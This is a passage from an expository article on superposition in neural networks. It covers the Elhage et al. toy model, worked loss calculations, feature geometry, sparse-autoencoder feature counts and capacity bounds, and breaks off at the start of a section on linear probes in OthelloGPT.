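Each input is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is 0 with probability S, called the sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues chose sparse features because most features of real data are usually absent. For example, most positions in an image don't show a dog's head, and most words don't refer to Martin Luther King.

The network compresses the input x into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct it:

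h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The matrix W has one column for each feature, and column W_i is the direction of feature i. Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the inner product of h with every direction, so the network reads each feature along the same direction it uses to store that feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The bias b is a list of constants that lets the network output the average value of a feature it doesn't store.

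Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance I_i for each feature:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

For comparison, Elhage and colleagues trained the same network without the ReLU.

The length of W_i is about 1 if the trained network stores feature i and about 0 if it doesn't. The sum of the squared components of all the other columns along W_i's direction shows whether the feature shares its dimension. This sum is 0 if the feature has a dimension to itself. If it is 1 or more, other features can together activate that direction as strongly as the feature itself.

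### Twenty features in five dimensions

In the first experiment, the network had 5 dimensions (m) to store 20 features (n). Each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before, so errors in the first feature counted almost 900 times as much as errors in the last.

Without the ReLU, the network stored the five most important features orthogonally and ignored the rest, at every level of sparsity. The network with the ReLU did the same when all features were always active. But as sparsity rose, it stored more than five. The less important features shared dimensions first, in antipodal pairs (two features with exactly opposite directions), while the most important features kept their own dimensions. At high sparsity, every stored feature shared dimensions with others, and negative biases appeared.

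A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions gave essentially the same result on a larger scale. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the basic results. The networks with and without a ReLU are otherwise identical, so the experiment shows that the ReLU makes superposition worthwhile in this setting.

### Feature benefit and interference

The network without the ReLU is easier to analyse. Suppose that the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and that there is no bias. The error in feature j is then

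x_j − x′_j = (1 − ‖W_j‖²) x_j − Σ_{i≠j} (W_j · W_i) x_i.

When we square this and average over inputs, the products of different features vanish because the features are independent. Adding up all the features gives

L = Σ_j I_j (1 − ‖W_j‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j · W_i)².

Elhage and colleagues call the first term feature benefit, because it falls as the network stores more features at full length. The second term is interference, which is zero only if the directions are orthogonal.

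With two features and one dimension, W can be (1, 0), which stores one feature and drops the other, or (1, −1), which stores both. If both features have importance 1, dropping one adds a penalty of 1 for the lost benefit. Storing both loses no benefit but adds a penalty of 2 for interference, 1 for each feature's effect on the other.

More generally, when all features are equally important, the loss is the sum of the squared entries of I − WᵀW, where I is the identity matrix. The rank of WᵀW is at most m, so at least n − m eigenvalues of I − WᵀW equal 1, and the loss is at least n − m. Storing m features orthogonally and dropping the rest achieves this minimum, as do some other arrangements. *The Persian Rug* (2024) likewise notes that when the features all have the same distribution, the loss of the linear model falls linearly as the number of dimensions grows, and the best solution is closely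 related to principal component analysis.

#### What the ReLU changes

With the ReLU, the loss depends on how many features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues split it up accordingly:

L = Sⁿ L₀ + (1 − S)Sⁿ⁻¹ L₁ + … + (1 − S)ⁿ Lₙ

Here L_k collects the losses on inputs with exactly k active features. When the features are very sparse, the first two terms dominate. L₀ only penalises positive biases, so L₁ matters most. If the active feature has the value 1, its terms are

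L₁ = Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(‖W_i‖² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(W_j · W_i + b_j)².

The two sums are again feature benefit and interference, but negative interference no longer adds to the loss. If feature i is active and W_j · W_i is negative, the network computes a negative number for feature j, and the ReLU turns it into 0, which is correct because feature j is absent. Without the ReLU, the negative number would count as an error.

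A negative bias can also remove small positive interference. Suppose two directions have a cosine of 0.2, both columns have a squared length of 1.25, and both biases are −0.25. If one feature is active with strength 1, it comes out as 1.25 − 0.25 = 1, and the other, inactive feature comes out as 1.25 × 0.2 − 0.25 = 0. However, the bias makes weak features come out too low. A feature of strength 0.5 comes out as 0.375, and one below 0.2 comes out as 0.

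When several features are active, their interference can add up, and the ReLU no longer removes all of it. Interference also makes the weights harder to interpret, because it produces entries in WᵀW that look like connections between features. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note by Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), calls such weights a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general rather than on one example.

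### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case can be worked out by hand. The losses below follow from the paper's definitions but are not quoted from it. Let both features have importance 1, and let p = 1 − S be the density, the probability that a feature is active.

**Storing both.** Let W = (1, −1) with zero bias, so h = x₁ − x₂. If only the first feature is active, the outputs are ReLU(x₁) = x₁ and ReLU(−x₁) = 0, which are both correct. The same holds if only the second is active. If both are active, the output for the larger one is the difference between them, and the output for the smaller one is 0. Each output is then wrong by the value of the smaller feature. The average square of the smaller of two random values between 0 and 1 is 1/6, so the two errors add up to 1/3 on average. Both features are active with probability p², which gives a cost of

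p²/3.

**Dropping one.** Let W = (1, 0). The network reconstructs the first feature perfectly, and its best guess for the second is the mean, p/2. The cost is the variance of the second feature. Its average square is p/3, so the variance is

p/3 − p²/4.

Storing both is cheaper when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, which means that p < 4/7.

| Density p | Cost of storing both | Cost of dropping one |
|---|---|---|
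| 0.01 | 0.00003 | 0.0033 |
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.031 |
| 4/7 ≈ 0.57 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.083 |

The losses differ because storing both features causes errors only when both are active, whereas dropping one causes errors whenever that feature is active. At a density of 0.1, storing both gives about one-ninth the loss of dropping one. Without the ReLU, storing both with these weights would give twice the loss of dropping one at every density, even with the best biases.

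If the second feature has a lower importance I, storing both costs (1 + I)p²/6 and dropping the second costs I(p/3 − p²/4). Storing both is then cheaper when

p < 2I / (1 + 2.5I).

For I = 0.1, the density has to be below 0.16. Storing a minor feature isn't worth risking errors in an important one unless the two rarely occur together.

#### Comparison with the trained networks

Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each point of a grid, varying the density from 0.01 to 1 and the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10. They discarded the worst network at each point and averaged the rest. They also calculated the losses of the solutions W = (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). Training and calculation both gave a diagram with three regions, in which the second feature is absent, has the dimension to itself or shares it with the first. As in the simple calculation above, sharing requires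 sparsity, and the density at which it starts depends on the relative importance of the features.

"Toy Models of Superposition" calls the boundaries phase changes, by analogy with melting or boiling. In the example, the two loss curves cross at p = 4/7, where the best of the three solutions jumps directly from (1, 0) to (1, −1). The paper uses the term loosely for any discontinuous change, while in physics it refers to very large systems.

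The exact boundary depends on which parameters the network can adjust. At p = 0.6, the loss is 0.110 if the network drops one feature and 0.120 if it stores both, but giving both outputs a bias of 0.1 reduces the loss from storing both to about 0.105. A network that can adjust its biases should therefore still store both features at densities slightly above 4/7.

Some of the boundaries are also less sharp than the three solutions suggest. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved the case without biases. He found that the best weights sometimes change smoothly with sparsity, which explains a blurry region where the three phases meet.

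He also found a fourth solution at high density, with both weights close to 1/√2, so that each output is the average of the two features. This solution is partly a result of leaving out the biases, because a network without them cannot output the mean of a feature it has dropped. Without biases, dropping one feature gives a loss of p/3, while averaging gives p/3 − p²/4, the same loss as dropping one feature and using the best bias.

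### How far the result depends on the model

Later work found superposition in larger versions of the model, but the transitions look different. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained networks with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. When the hidden layer was narrow, the features split into two groups, one with vectors of normal length and the other with vectors close to zero, though nothing in the data distinguished them. The networks always stored more features than the layer had dimensions. As the layer widened, the fraction of features stored rose continuously to 1 rather than jumping. The paper's formula for the loss from a dropped feature also gives p/3 − p²/4 for feature values between 0 and 1.

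They found that the width needed to store every feature is roughly proportional to E log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active at once. With 10,000 features, doubling E from 50 to 100 would increase the required width by a factor of about 1.7. The same expression appears in compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse vectors from a few measurements.

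*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) explains why features often get either a whole dimension or none. It defines a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension the feature uses. When each increase in a feature's capacity reduces the loss by more than the previous one, it is best to give some features whole dimensions and the others nothing. It is best to divide the dimensions among many features when each increase reduces the loss by less than the one before.

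In their own toy model, which squares its activations instead of applying a ReLU, sharing helps only if the features have a kurtosis above 3. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a variable with mean 0 and variance 1, and it is high when the variable is usually near zero but occasionally large. For a feature that is active with probability p and then takes a random value between −1 and 1, the kurtosis is 1.8/p, so sharing helps only if p < 0.6. This threshold is close to 4/7, but the two models differ in their tasks as well as their nonlinear functions, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

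When Sachan reproduced the original experiments, the phase diagram changed considerably with the choice of activation function. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the diagrams of trained networks show the solutions training reached, which may not be the best.

The result also depends on the loss. *alternative models of superposition*, a forum post with explicitly tentative findings, describes a loss that counts errors only in the active features. With this loss, dozens of features fit into two dimensions, but the network isn't penalised for reporting absent features. If only one feature were active at a time, a network could give every feature the same direction and score perfectly, even though its output wouldn't show which feature was present. Ordinary squared error is therefore a better test of whether features remain distinguishable.

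The features in the basic model are independent, so interference is purely harmful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Mediano, 2026) used word occurrences from internet text instead and found that interference can help when features are correlated. If two words often appear together, evidence for one is also evidence for the other.

### When neurons line up with features

The basic toy model doesn't explain polysemantic neurons by itself, because no coordinate of its hidden layer is special. If O is any rotation, replacing W with OW leaves WᵀW unchanged, so the network's outputs stay the same. A coordinate is therefore no more likely to match a feature than any other direction.

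Elhage and colleagues say a layer has a privileged basis if the network's design makes its coordinates special, for example by applying a nonlinear function to each one separately. The neurons in the hidden layers of a transformer have a privileged basis. Word embeddings don't, and neither does a transformer's residual stream, the vector to which each layer adds its output.

To create a privileged basis, "Toy Models of Superposition" applies a ReLU to the hidden layer too, so that h = ReLU(Wx). This network has 10 features and 5 neurons. For each configuration, the paper shows the network with the lowest loss out of 1,000 trained copies.

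| Density | Neurons with one feature | Remaining neurons | Features stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | none | 5 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 2 neurons store 3 features | 6 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 3 neurons store 5 features | 7 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 4 neurons store 6 features | 7 |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 5 neurons store 8 features | 8 |
| 0.04 or less | 0 | each feature uses a pair of neurons | 10 |

The same network can thus have both clean and polysemantic neurons, as InceptionV1 does, and sparser features produce more polysemantic neurons. But the ReLU in this network's hidden layer only restricts how the network can store features. If the hidden layer has a bias, training makes it large enough to keep the neurons positive, so the ReLU does nothing.

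The next task did need the hidden ReLU. Features could now be negative, and the network had to output the absolute value of each one. Two neurons can do this for one feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so the network's 40 neurons could handle 20 features without superposition. Elhage and colleagues gave it 100. At densities of 1 and 0.3, each neuron was used for a single feature. A few neurons were slightly polysemantic at 0.1, and all 40 were highly polysemantic at 0.001. A network can therefore compute with features in superposition as well as store them.

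One trained network contained neurons in which one feature interferes with another more strongly than the reverse. Such a neuron receives two features with weights 2 and 1/2, and passes them on with weights 1/2 and 2. Each feature keeps its original strength, because 2 × 1/2 = 1. But the first feature affects the second feature's output with a weight of 2 × 2 = 4, while the second affects the first feature's output with a weight of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Another neuron then lowers the second output when the first feature would wrongly raise it, and the final ReLU sets the resulting negative value to zero.

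### Do networks choose directions?

The toy model cannot show whether a network free to store features in some other way would use directions, because its encoder is linear by construction. The formula h = Wx gives every feature a direction before training starts, and training determines only the lengths of these directions and the angles between them. The experiments do show how many directions a network can use.

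Elhage and colleagues give separate arguments for expecting linear storage. The first is that simple computations naturally produce directions. A neuron that compares its input with a template outputs a larger number when the match is better, and the next layer receives that number multiplied by a fixed list of weights. A feature that one neuron computes is therefore written along one direction. But a feature may need several neurons, and their output weights need not be parallel. The argument shows that linear storage is easy to achieve, but it doesn't rule out alternatives.

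Superposition weakens the second argument, that the next layer can read a linearly stored feature in a single step. The features are still stored linearly, but reading them accurately requires a nonlinear function and sparsity. When the toy model stores two features as +1 and −1, the hidden layer contains only x₁ − x₂. If the features are equally common and independent, the best linear prediction of x₁ from this number explains half of its variance, however sparse the features are. A prediction that uses the ReLU explains about 95% at a density of 0.1.

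Garg and colleagues prove a more general limit. If up to k features can be active at once, and a linear reader must recover every feature to within a fixed error whichever ones are active, the number of dimensions must grow almost as fast as k². For a nonlinear method that searches for a sparse explanation of the whole activation, it must grow only in proportion to k, apart from a logarithmic factor. With 100 active features, that means 10,000 dimensions for the linear reader and 100 for the nonlinear method, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

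They also show that giving the reader a bias and an activation function doesn't help much. This is compatible with the ReLU's success in the toy model, because their guarantee covers every possible combination of active features, while the toy model minimises the average error. If both features in the example have the same value, the hidden layer contains 0, and the network misses both.

The one-step argument therefore holds only when few features are active relative to the number of dimensions. Even then, a feature can be stored along one direction and read along another, although the toy model requires the two to be the same. Garg and colleagues construct cases in which they are almost orthogonal.

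The third argument is that directions help networks generalise. If plurality has its own direction, a later layer that learns to use it for some nouns can apply the same weights to others. Hinton and colleagues saw this advantage in overlapping patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas. The advantage depends on a feature having similar consequences across many inputs, so it gives little reason to expect directions for idiosyncratic facts. It also doesn't guarantee that training will find the shared direction. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, geometric alignment between categories appeared late in training and only under some settings.

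#### Storing two numbers in one

Elhage and colleagues also considered what a nonlinear scheme might look like. Two numbers x and y between 0 and 1 can be packed into a single number t by rounding x down to one of Z levels and using y to fill in the gap between levels:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z,

where ⌊Zx⌋ is Zx rounded down. With Z = 10, the numbers 0.37 and 0.52 become 0.352. The first digit shows that x is between 0.3 and 0.4, and the remaining digits give y exactly. If the decoder guesses the middle of the interval for x, the average squared error is 0.0008. Dropping one of the two numbers would cost 0.083, about a hundred times as much. No single direction represents x or y in this scheme, since the space has only one dimension and both features use it.

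An ordinary network can't compute the sudden jumps between levels exactly, but it can approximate them with steep slopes. Elhage and colleagues found that even a crude three-level version had a lower error than linear compression when both numbers were always active. They still doubt that networks use such schemes widely, because a network would have to unpack the numbers before computing with them, training might struggle to find matching encoders and decoders, and the extra neurons could outweigh the dimensions saved. They estimate that the three-level version needs about 36 neurons to save one dimension. They also expect superposition to compare better with these schemes when features are sparse and there are many dimensions, but they call this an intuition.

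A direct test would be to train networks on random, uncorrelated features, with several nonlinear layers before and after a very narrow one. Such a network could represent the features as directions or in some other way.

Some networks do learn nonlinear storage. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) found recurrent networks that store several items in the same subspace at different orders of magnitude, much as the digits of t store x and y. Every direction in the subspace mixes several items. This is a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis, according to which all features are directions, but it doesn't show how common such storage is in large language models.

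## Controlled training: how stored features are arranged, and whether real networks match

In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, two features can share one dimension if they point in opposite directions. With more dimensions, features can share space in other ways, and training usually arranges them in a few regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues doubted that large networks contain the same shapes. Later researchers have tested broader predictions about how the loss depends on a network's width and how many features a layer stores.

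### How much of a dimension each feature gets

Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of feature i as

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²,

where Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. If no other feature has a component along W_i, the sum equals ‖W_i‖² and D_i is 1. Every feature that does have such a component increases the sum and lowers D_i. A feature that the network doesn't store has a dimensionality of 0.

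When all the vectors have length 1, each term in the sum is a squared cosine. The table shows the calculation for four regular shapes.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Cosines with the other features | Sum | D_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −0.5 (twice) | 1.5 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −0.33 (three times) | 1.33 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 (twice), −0.81 (twice) | 2.5 | 2/5 |

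In each case D_i is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features, so eight features sharing three dimensions equally get 3/8 each. The matching shape is a square antiprism, a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees.

To see which shapes occur, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store 400 features in 30 dimensions. Within each network, all the features were equally important and equally sparse, but sparsity varied between networks. As sparsity rose, the average number of dimensions per stored feature stayed near 1 at first, then near 1/2 over a wide range, rather than falling smoothly. At 1/2, a network stores about 60 features in 30 opposed pairs and drops the other 340, even though they are equally important.

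The dimensionalities of individual features clustered at 0, 3/8, 2/5, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. During training, features jumped between these values, and the loss dropped suddenly when they did. Researchers at OpenAI reproduced both the clusters and the jumps with their own code, so a programming error is unlikely to explain them.

### Features as points that repel each other

These shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons on a sphere would arrange themselves to minimise their energy. Suppose that every stored feature has length 1 and the same importance, that the biases are zero, and that one feature is active at a time with strength 1. The loss from interference is then

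Σ_{i≠j} ReLU(W_i · W_j)².

Two features add to this sum only if the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. They therefore act like points on a sphere that repel each other only at short range, unlike electrons, which repel at any distance.

This helps explain why the average stays at 1/2. By a standard result in geometry, an m-dimensional space can hold at most 2m directions that are all at least 90 degrees apart, and m opposed pairs on orthogonal axes reach this limit. A network can therefore store up to two features per dimension without positive interference. Storing more causes some positive interference, as in the pentagon, where neighbouring features are 72 degrees apart.

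Some solutions to the Thomson problem consist of smaller shapes in orthogonal subspaces. Five points on an ordinary sphere form a triangle around the equator, with one point at each pole. On average they have 3/5 of a dimension each, but the three on the equator have 2/3 and the two at the poles have 1/2. The trained networks showed clusters at 2/3 and 1/2 and none at 3/5. Features in orthogonal subspaces don't interfere with each other, so splitting the space limits how many features can interfere at once. This splitting may also explain why two- and three-dimensional shapes appear in a layer with 30 dimensions.

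The shapes change when the features are not identical. Elhage and colleagues found that five features with a density of 0.05 form a regular pentagon in two dimensions. If one of them is active more often, the other four move away from it. If it is about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution changes abruptly to two opposed pairs, and the network drops the rare feature.

### Correlated and anticorrelated features

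Real features are rarely independent. An image that shows fur is likely to show ears too, while other features exclude each other. Elhage and colleagues simulated both cases. In a correlated set, all the features are active at the same time, but their strengths vary independently. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is active at a time.

Opposite directions suit features that never occur together, because the ReLU removes the interference when only one is active. They work poorly for features that always occur together, because the two would partly cancel every time. Orthogonal directions avoid errors in both cases but use more dimensions.

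The networks behaved accordingly. With two correlated pairs in two dimensions, they made the members of each pair orthogonal, and with two anticorrelated pairs they made the members opposite. With three correlated pairs, two dimensions left no room to make every pair orthogonal, so the six features formed a hexagon, which six independent features would not do. The members of each pair were side by side, so they strengthened each other instead of cancelling.

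When a network has even less space, with room for only one of two correlated features a and b, it merges them. It stores their combination, (a + b)/√2, and outputs their average for both. If their strengths are 0.6 and 0.8, it outputs 0.7 for both, which gives a total squared error of 0.02. Storing only a and outputting 0 for b would give an error of 0.64. In the experiment with three pairs, all the features stayed separate up to a density of about 0.05. At higher densities the pairs merged one after another, and all three had merged by about 0.25.

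If a layer had merged fur and ears into one direction, a probe could detect either of them to some extent, but moving an activation along that direction would change both. Finding one direction for a concept such as gender therefore doesn't show that the network represents a single property there. The direction might represent several properties that usually occur together in the training data.

Correlation between features can also hide superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions. The directions within each set were nearly orthogonal, but directions from different sets overlapped. A researcher who studied only inputs with features from one set would see almost no superposition, and principal component analysis might work well on those inputs. Elhage and colleagues warn that a description based on such a subset of inputs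 can't support claims about how a network behaves on all inputs.

### Which results might carry over

Elhage and colleagues write that the geometric structure seems "too elegant to be true", and that there is a good chance it is at least partly specific to the toy model. They expect real networks to have both superposition and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons. They call the results on geometry and training "much more uncertain".

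"Toy Models of Superposition" bases its case for superposition in real networks partly on the absolute-value network, which computed with features in superposition. It also cites patterns in real neurons, such as the larger share of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1's later layers. The toy model would predict this if later layers detect rarer features, such as floppy ears rather than edges.

Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence of superposition, however, because they can have other causes. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) list several in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, including features that are rotated relative to the neurons, and noise during training that forces a network to spread each feature over many neurons. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, is one source of such noise. Earlier work had found that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic,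 but in Bereska and colleagues' experiments it reduced the number of features by up to half. Polysemanticity can therefore increase while superposition decreases.

Guo and colleagues note that polytopes and opposed pairs appear when a network has few dimensions and few active features, so these regular shapes may also depend on both numbers being small. When both are large, theorists expect a statistical pattern in which every pair of directions is nearly orthogonal and only the average overlap matters. That average is easier to look for in a language model than regular shapes such as pentagons.

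### Superposition and the benefit of width

Larger language models predict text better, with loss falling roughly as a power of model size. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that superposition is an important reason for this. They used a version of the toy model in which features, like words, differ in how often they occur, and they controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay. Ordinary weight decay shrinks the weights, so the network stores only the most frequent features. Negative weight decay pushes every feature's vector towards length 1, so the network stores them all.

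When the network stores only frequent features ("weak superposition"), the loss comes mainly from the features it drops. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1. If a network of width m stores the top m features, the total frequency of the rest is proportional to 1/m^(α−1), and so is the loss. For α = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13%. If the frequencies follow some other rule, the loss isn't a power of the width.

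When the network stores everything ("strong superposition"), the loss comes from interference. For n vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, the average squared cosine between two different vectors is at least

(n − m) / (m(n − 1)),

which is close to 1/m when n is much larger than m. The squared error is proportional to the squared cosine, so doubling the width halves the loss. Liu and colleagues found this for a wide range of feature frequencies. When a few features were far more common than the rest (α above 1.5), the loss fell even faster. They observed this rule in the trained networks but did not prove it.

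They then examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and used its row in the language model head as its direction. The head is the matrix that turns the last activation into a score for every possible next token. The average squared cosine between rows was roughly proportional to 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on model size was proportional to 1/m^α, with α = 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study scaling, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

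These exponents are slightly below 1, the value strong superposition predicts, but weak superposition fits far worse. Token frequencies have an α close to 1, so under weak superposition the loss would hardly fall with width.

The overlaps themselves are less informative, because random vectors also have an average squared cosine of 1/m, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can't have orthogonal rows in a few thousand dimensions. The result also concerns tokens at the output, so it doesn't show that the middle layers store concepts such as gender in superposition. Wider models in these families also tend to have more layers, so the lower loss may not be due to width alone. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the errors from too little depth happen to shrink at a similar rate.

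#### Partial and full representation

Strong superposition does not arise in every network, since the narrow toy networks of Guo and colleagues dropped some of their identical features. Width matters because dropping a feature increases the loss by the same amount at any width, whereas storing it causes interference that decreases as the layer gets wider.

For n equally frequent features, of which E are active on average, the loss in a very narrow layer is proportional to E and depends little on the width m. In a wide layer it is approximately proportional to

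(E² / m) × log(n/E).

The two losses are similar when the width is a constant times E log(n/E), which is the width the networks needed to store every feature. The 1/m rule of Liu and colleagues holds only above this width. With n = 10,000 features and E = 50 active, E log(n/E) is about 265.

Unequal frequencies lower the loss but raise the critical width, because the model stores rare features last. A language model might therefore store all of its common concepts and drop many rare ones. We can't use the theory to predict where the boundary falls in a particular model, because nobody knows how many concepts there are or how many are active at a time.

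### Counting features with sparse autoencoders

To count the features in a real layer, researchers first have to find them. One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild the layer's activations by adding up directions from a learned list, each at some strength. The list usually has more directions than the layer has neurons, but a penalty on the strengths makes the autoencoder use only a few of them for each input. Researchers treat each direction in the list as a candidate feature.

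Bereska and colleagues turn this list into a measure of superposition. They calculate each feature's share p_i of the total strength over many inputs, and define the number of effective features as

F = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i).

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one of them has 97% of the total and the others 1% each, F is about 1.2. A layer with N neurons is in superposition if F is greater than N.

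This measure had a correlation of 0.94 with values computed directly from the weights of 100 toy networks that stored 20 features in 5 dimensions. It also fit the theory's prediction that superposition does not occur when most features are active on most inputs. Bereska and colleagues compressed small transformers trained on two such tasks, sorting and reversing a sequence. F never rose clearly above N, and further compression made the networks fail.

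In one early layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, about 21,000 features of a sparse autoencoder were active at least some of the time. The paper reports 5,600 effective features in its text but 10,000 in a caption, which would be about eleven or twenty times the number of neurons, respectively.

The count depends on the autoencoder's settings. In a test on networks with 64 neurons, F levelled off as the list of directions grew if the penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty, F kept growing because the autoencoder split single features into ever finer ones. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks under identical settings rather than relying on absolute counts.

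One such comparison contradicted a prediction of the toy model. Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. Superposition should make them easier to construct, because an attacker can change one feature's output by slightly altering many features that interfere with it. In the toy model, vulnerability to these attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Elhage and colleagues inferred that a network trained to resist them would have to lose superposition.

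Bereska and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. With two classes, training against attacks increased the number of effective features, by up to a factor of two. With ten classes, the number often fell, by up to 60%. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. Resisting attacks doesn't always require less superposition, though superposition may still contribute to vulnerability.

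#### What the features confirm

Sparse autoencoders have extracted millions of interpretable features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI obtained similar results with GPT-4. Bereska and colleagues also cite evidence that changing activations along feature directions alters a model's behaviour predictably. These results support two parts of the linear representation hypothesis: a layer can have many more meaningful directions than dimensions, and at least some of those directions affect the output.

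Finding features with a sparse autoencoder doesn't show that activations are sums of feature directions, because the method assumes they are. Its output is always a sum of directions with nonnegative strengths, so even if a feature lay on a curve, the autoencoder would still describe it using directions. If it rebuilds the activations well from a few directions at a time, that is evidence for the assumption, but the part it fails to rebuild could have some other structure. The number of features it finds also doesn't settle how many the network has, because an autoencoder with more directions can split one feature into several.

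A change in behaviour is also open to the objection about dormant pathways, because the network might not use the direction on ordinary inputs.

### How many features fit

The limit that Garg and colleagues prove for linear readers also helps to estimate how many features fit in a layer. Suppose that n features have storage directions a_i and reading directions b_i in m dimensions, and that at most k are active at once, with strengths between −1 and 1. For a linear reader to recover every strength to within a fixed error ε,

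- a width proportional to k² log n is enough, and
- a width of at least a constant times (k² / log k) × log(n/k) is necessary, as long as n is large compared with k³.

For a nonlinear reader, a width proportional to k log(n/k) is enough.

The first bound follows from the earlier count of random, nearly orthogonal directions. If every pair of directions has a cosine below ε/k, and each feature is read along its storage direction, then k active features together disturb a reading by less than ε.

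The second proof considers the matrix of all inner products b_i · a_j. Accurate reading requires values near 1 on the diagonal and small values elsewhere. But the matrix has rank at most m, and a theorem by Alon shows that a low-rank matrix can't be that close to the identity. Garg and colleagues apply this theorem to many subsets of the features to show that, if m is too small, some reading direction picks up interference of the same sign from k different features. Activating all k features together then pushes the error above ε.

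#### Numbers for a width of 4,096

The proof of the first bound contains explicit constants, so we can apply it to LLaMA 7B, whose activations have m = 4,096 dimensions. Let ε be 0.5, just small enough to tell an active feature of strength 1 from an inactive one. The proof guarantees room for any number of features below exp(mε²/4k²), which is exp(256/k²).

| Features active at once | Features guaranteed to fit |
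|---|---|
| 2 | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 2 × 10¹² |
| 4 | 9 million |
| 5 | 28,000 |
| 6 | 1,200 |

With six active features, the guaranteed number of features is already below the 4,096 that orthogonal directions can store without interference. The true maximum may be much higher, but we can't calculate how much higher from the second bound because its constant is unknown.

The guarantee covers even the worst combination of active features, but interference usually cancels in part. If 40 features with random directions are active at strength 1, their interference with an inactive feature has a standard deviation of √(40/4096), or about 0.1. The inactive feature would read above 0.5 about once in five million cases. With 100 active features, the standard deviation is 0.16, and this would happen about 700 times in a million. If rare errors are acceptable, a linear reader can therefore handle dozens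 of active features at this width, but probably not hundreds.

If 100 features out of a million are active, reading them nonlinearly takes about 900 dimensions and reading them linearly takes about 20,000. These estimates include the logarithmic factors but leave out the unknown constants.

The number of features that fit grows exponentially with width only if the number active at once stays fixed. Elhage and colleagues point out that if each feature keeps the same density instead, adding features also increases the number active at once. The number that fit is then only proportional to the width, even when features are read nonlinearly. At a density of 0.001, their formula gives about 145 features per dimension, times an unknown constant.

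#### Storage and reading directions

The proofs also limit what we can learn from the angles between features. Reading is accurate if each reading direction is nearly orthogonal to the other features' storage directions, but the storage directions need not be orthogonal to one another. Garg and colleagues show this by adding one large vector to every storage direction and a second large vector, nearly orthogonal to the first, to every reading direction. All the storage directions are then almost parallel, and so are all the reading directions, but every feature remains readable. But if all the vectors must have length 1, then as the error approaches zero, each feature's two directions converge and different features become orthogonal.

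The distinction applies to sparse autoencoders, which usually learn one set of weights to read features and another to rebuild the activations. The two sets often differ, and researchers have been unsure which gives a feature's true direction. Garg and colleagues say both can. Bereska and colleagues forced the two sets to be equal in the autoencoders they trained themselves, so those experiments can't show whether a network uses different directions for reading and rebuilding.

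## Tests of linearity in language models

Toy models and word embeddings cannot show whether a deep network stores concepts linearly when training does not require it to. Tests on transformers have found many linear concepts, including one that researchers first thought was nonlinear, but also concepts that no single direction captures.

### Mine and yours in Othello

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs between it and another disc of its own colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on lists of random legal moves to predict which moves could come next. The training data didn't describe the board, but nonlinear probes could read the state of the board accurately from the network's activations. Linear probes did poorly, which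 seemed to show that the network stored the board nonlinearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same network with different labels. The probes classified each square as holding a disc of the current player ("mine"), a disc of the opponent ("yours") or nothing, instead of as black, white or empty. The table gives their accuracy at four of the network's eight layers, numbered from 0.

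| Probe | Layer 0 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2% | 74.9% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
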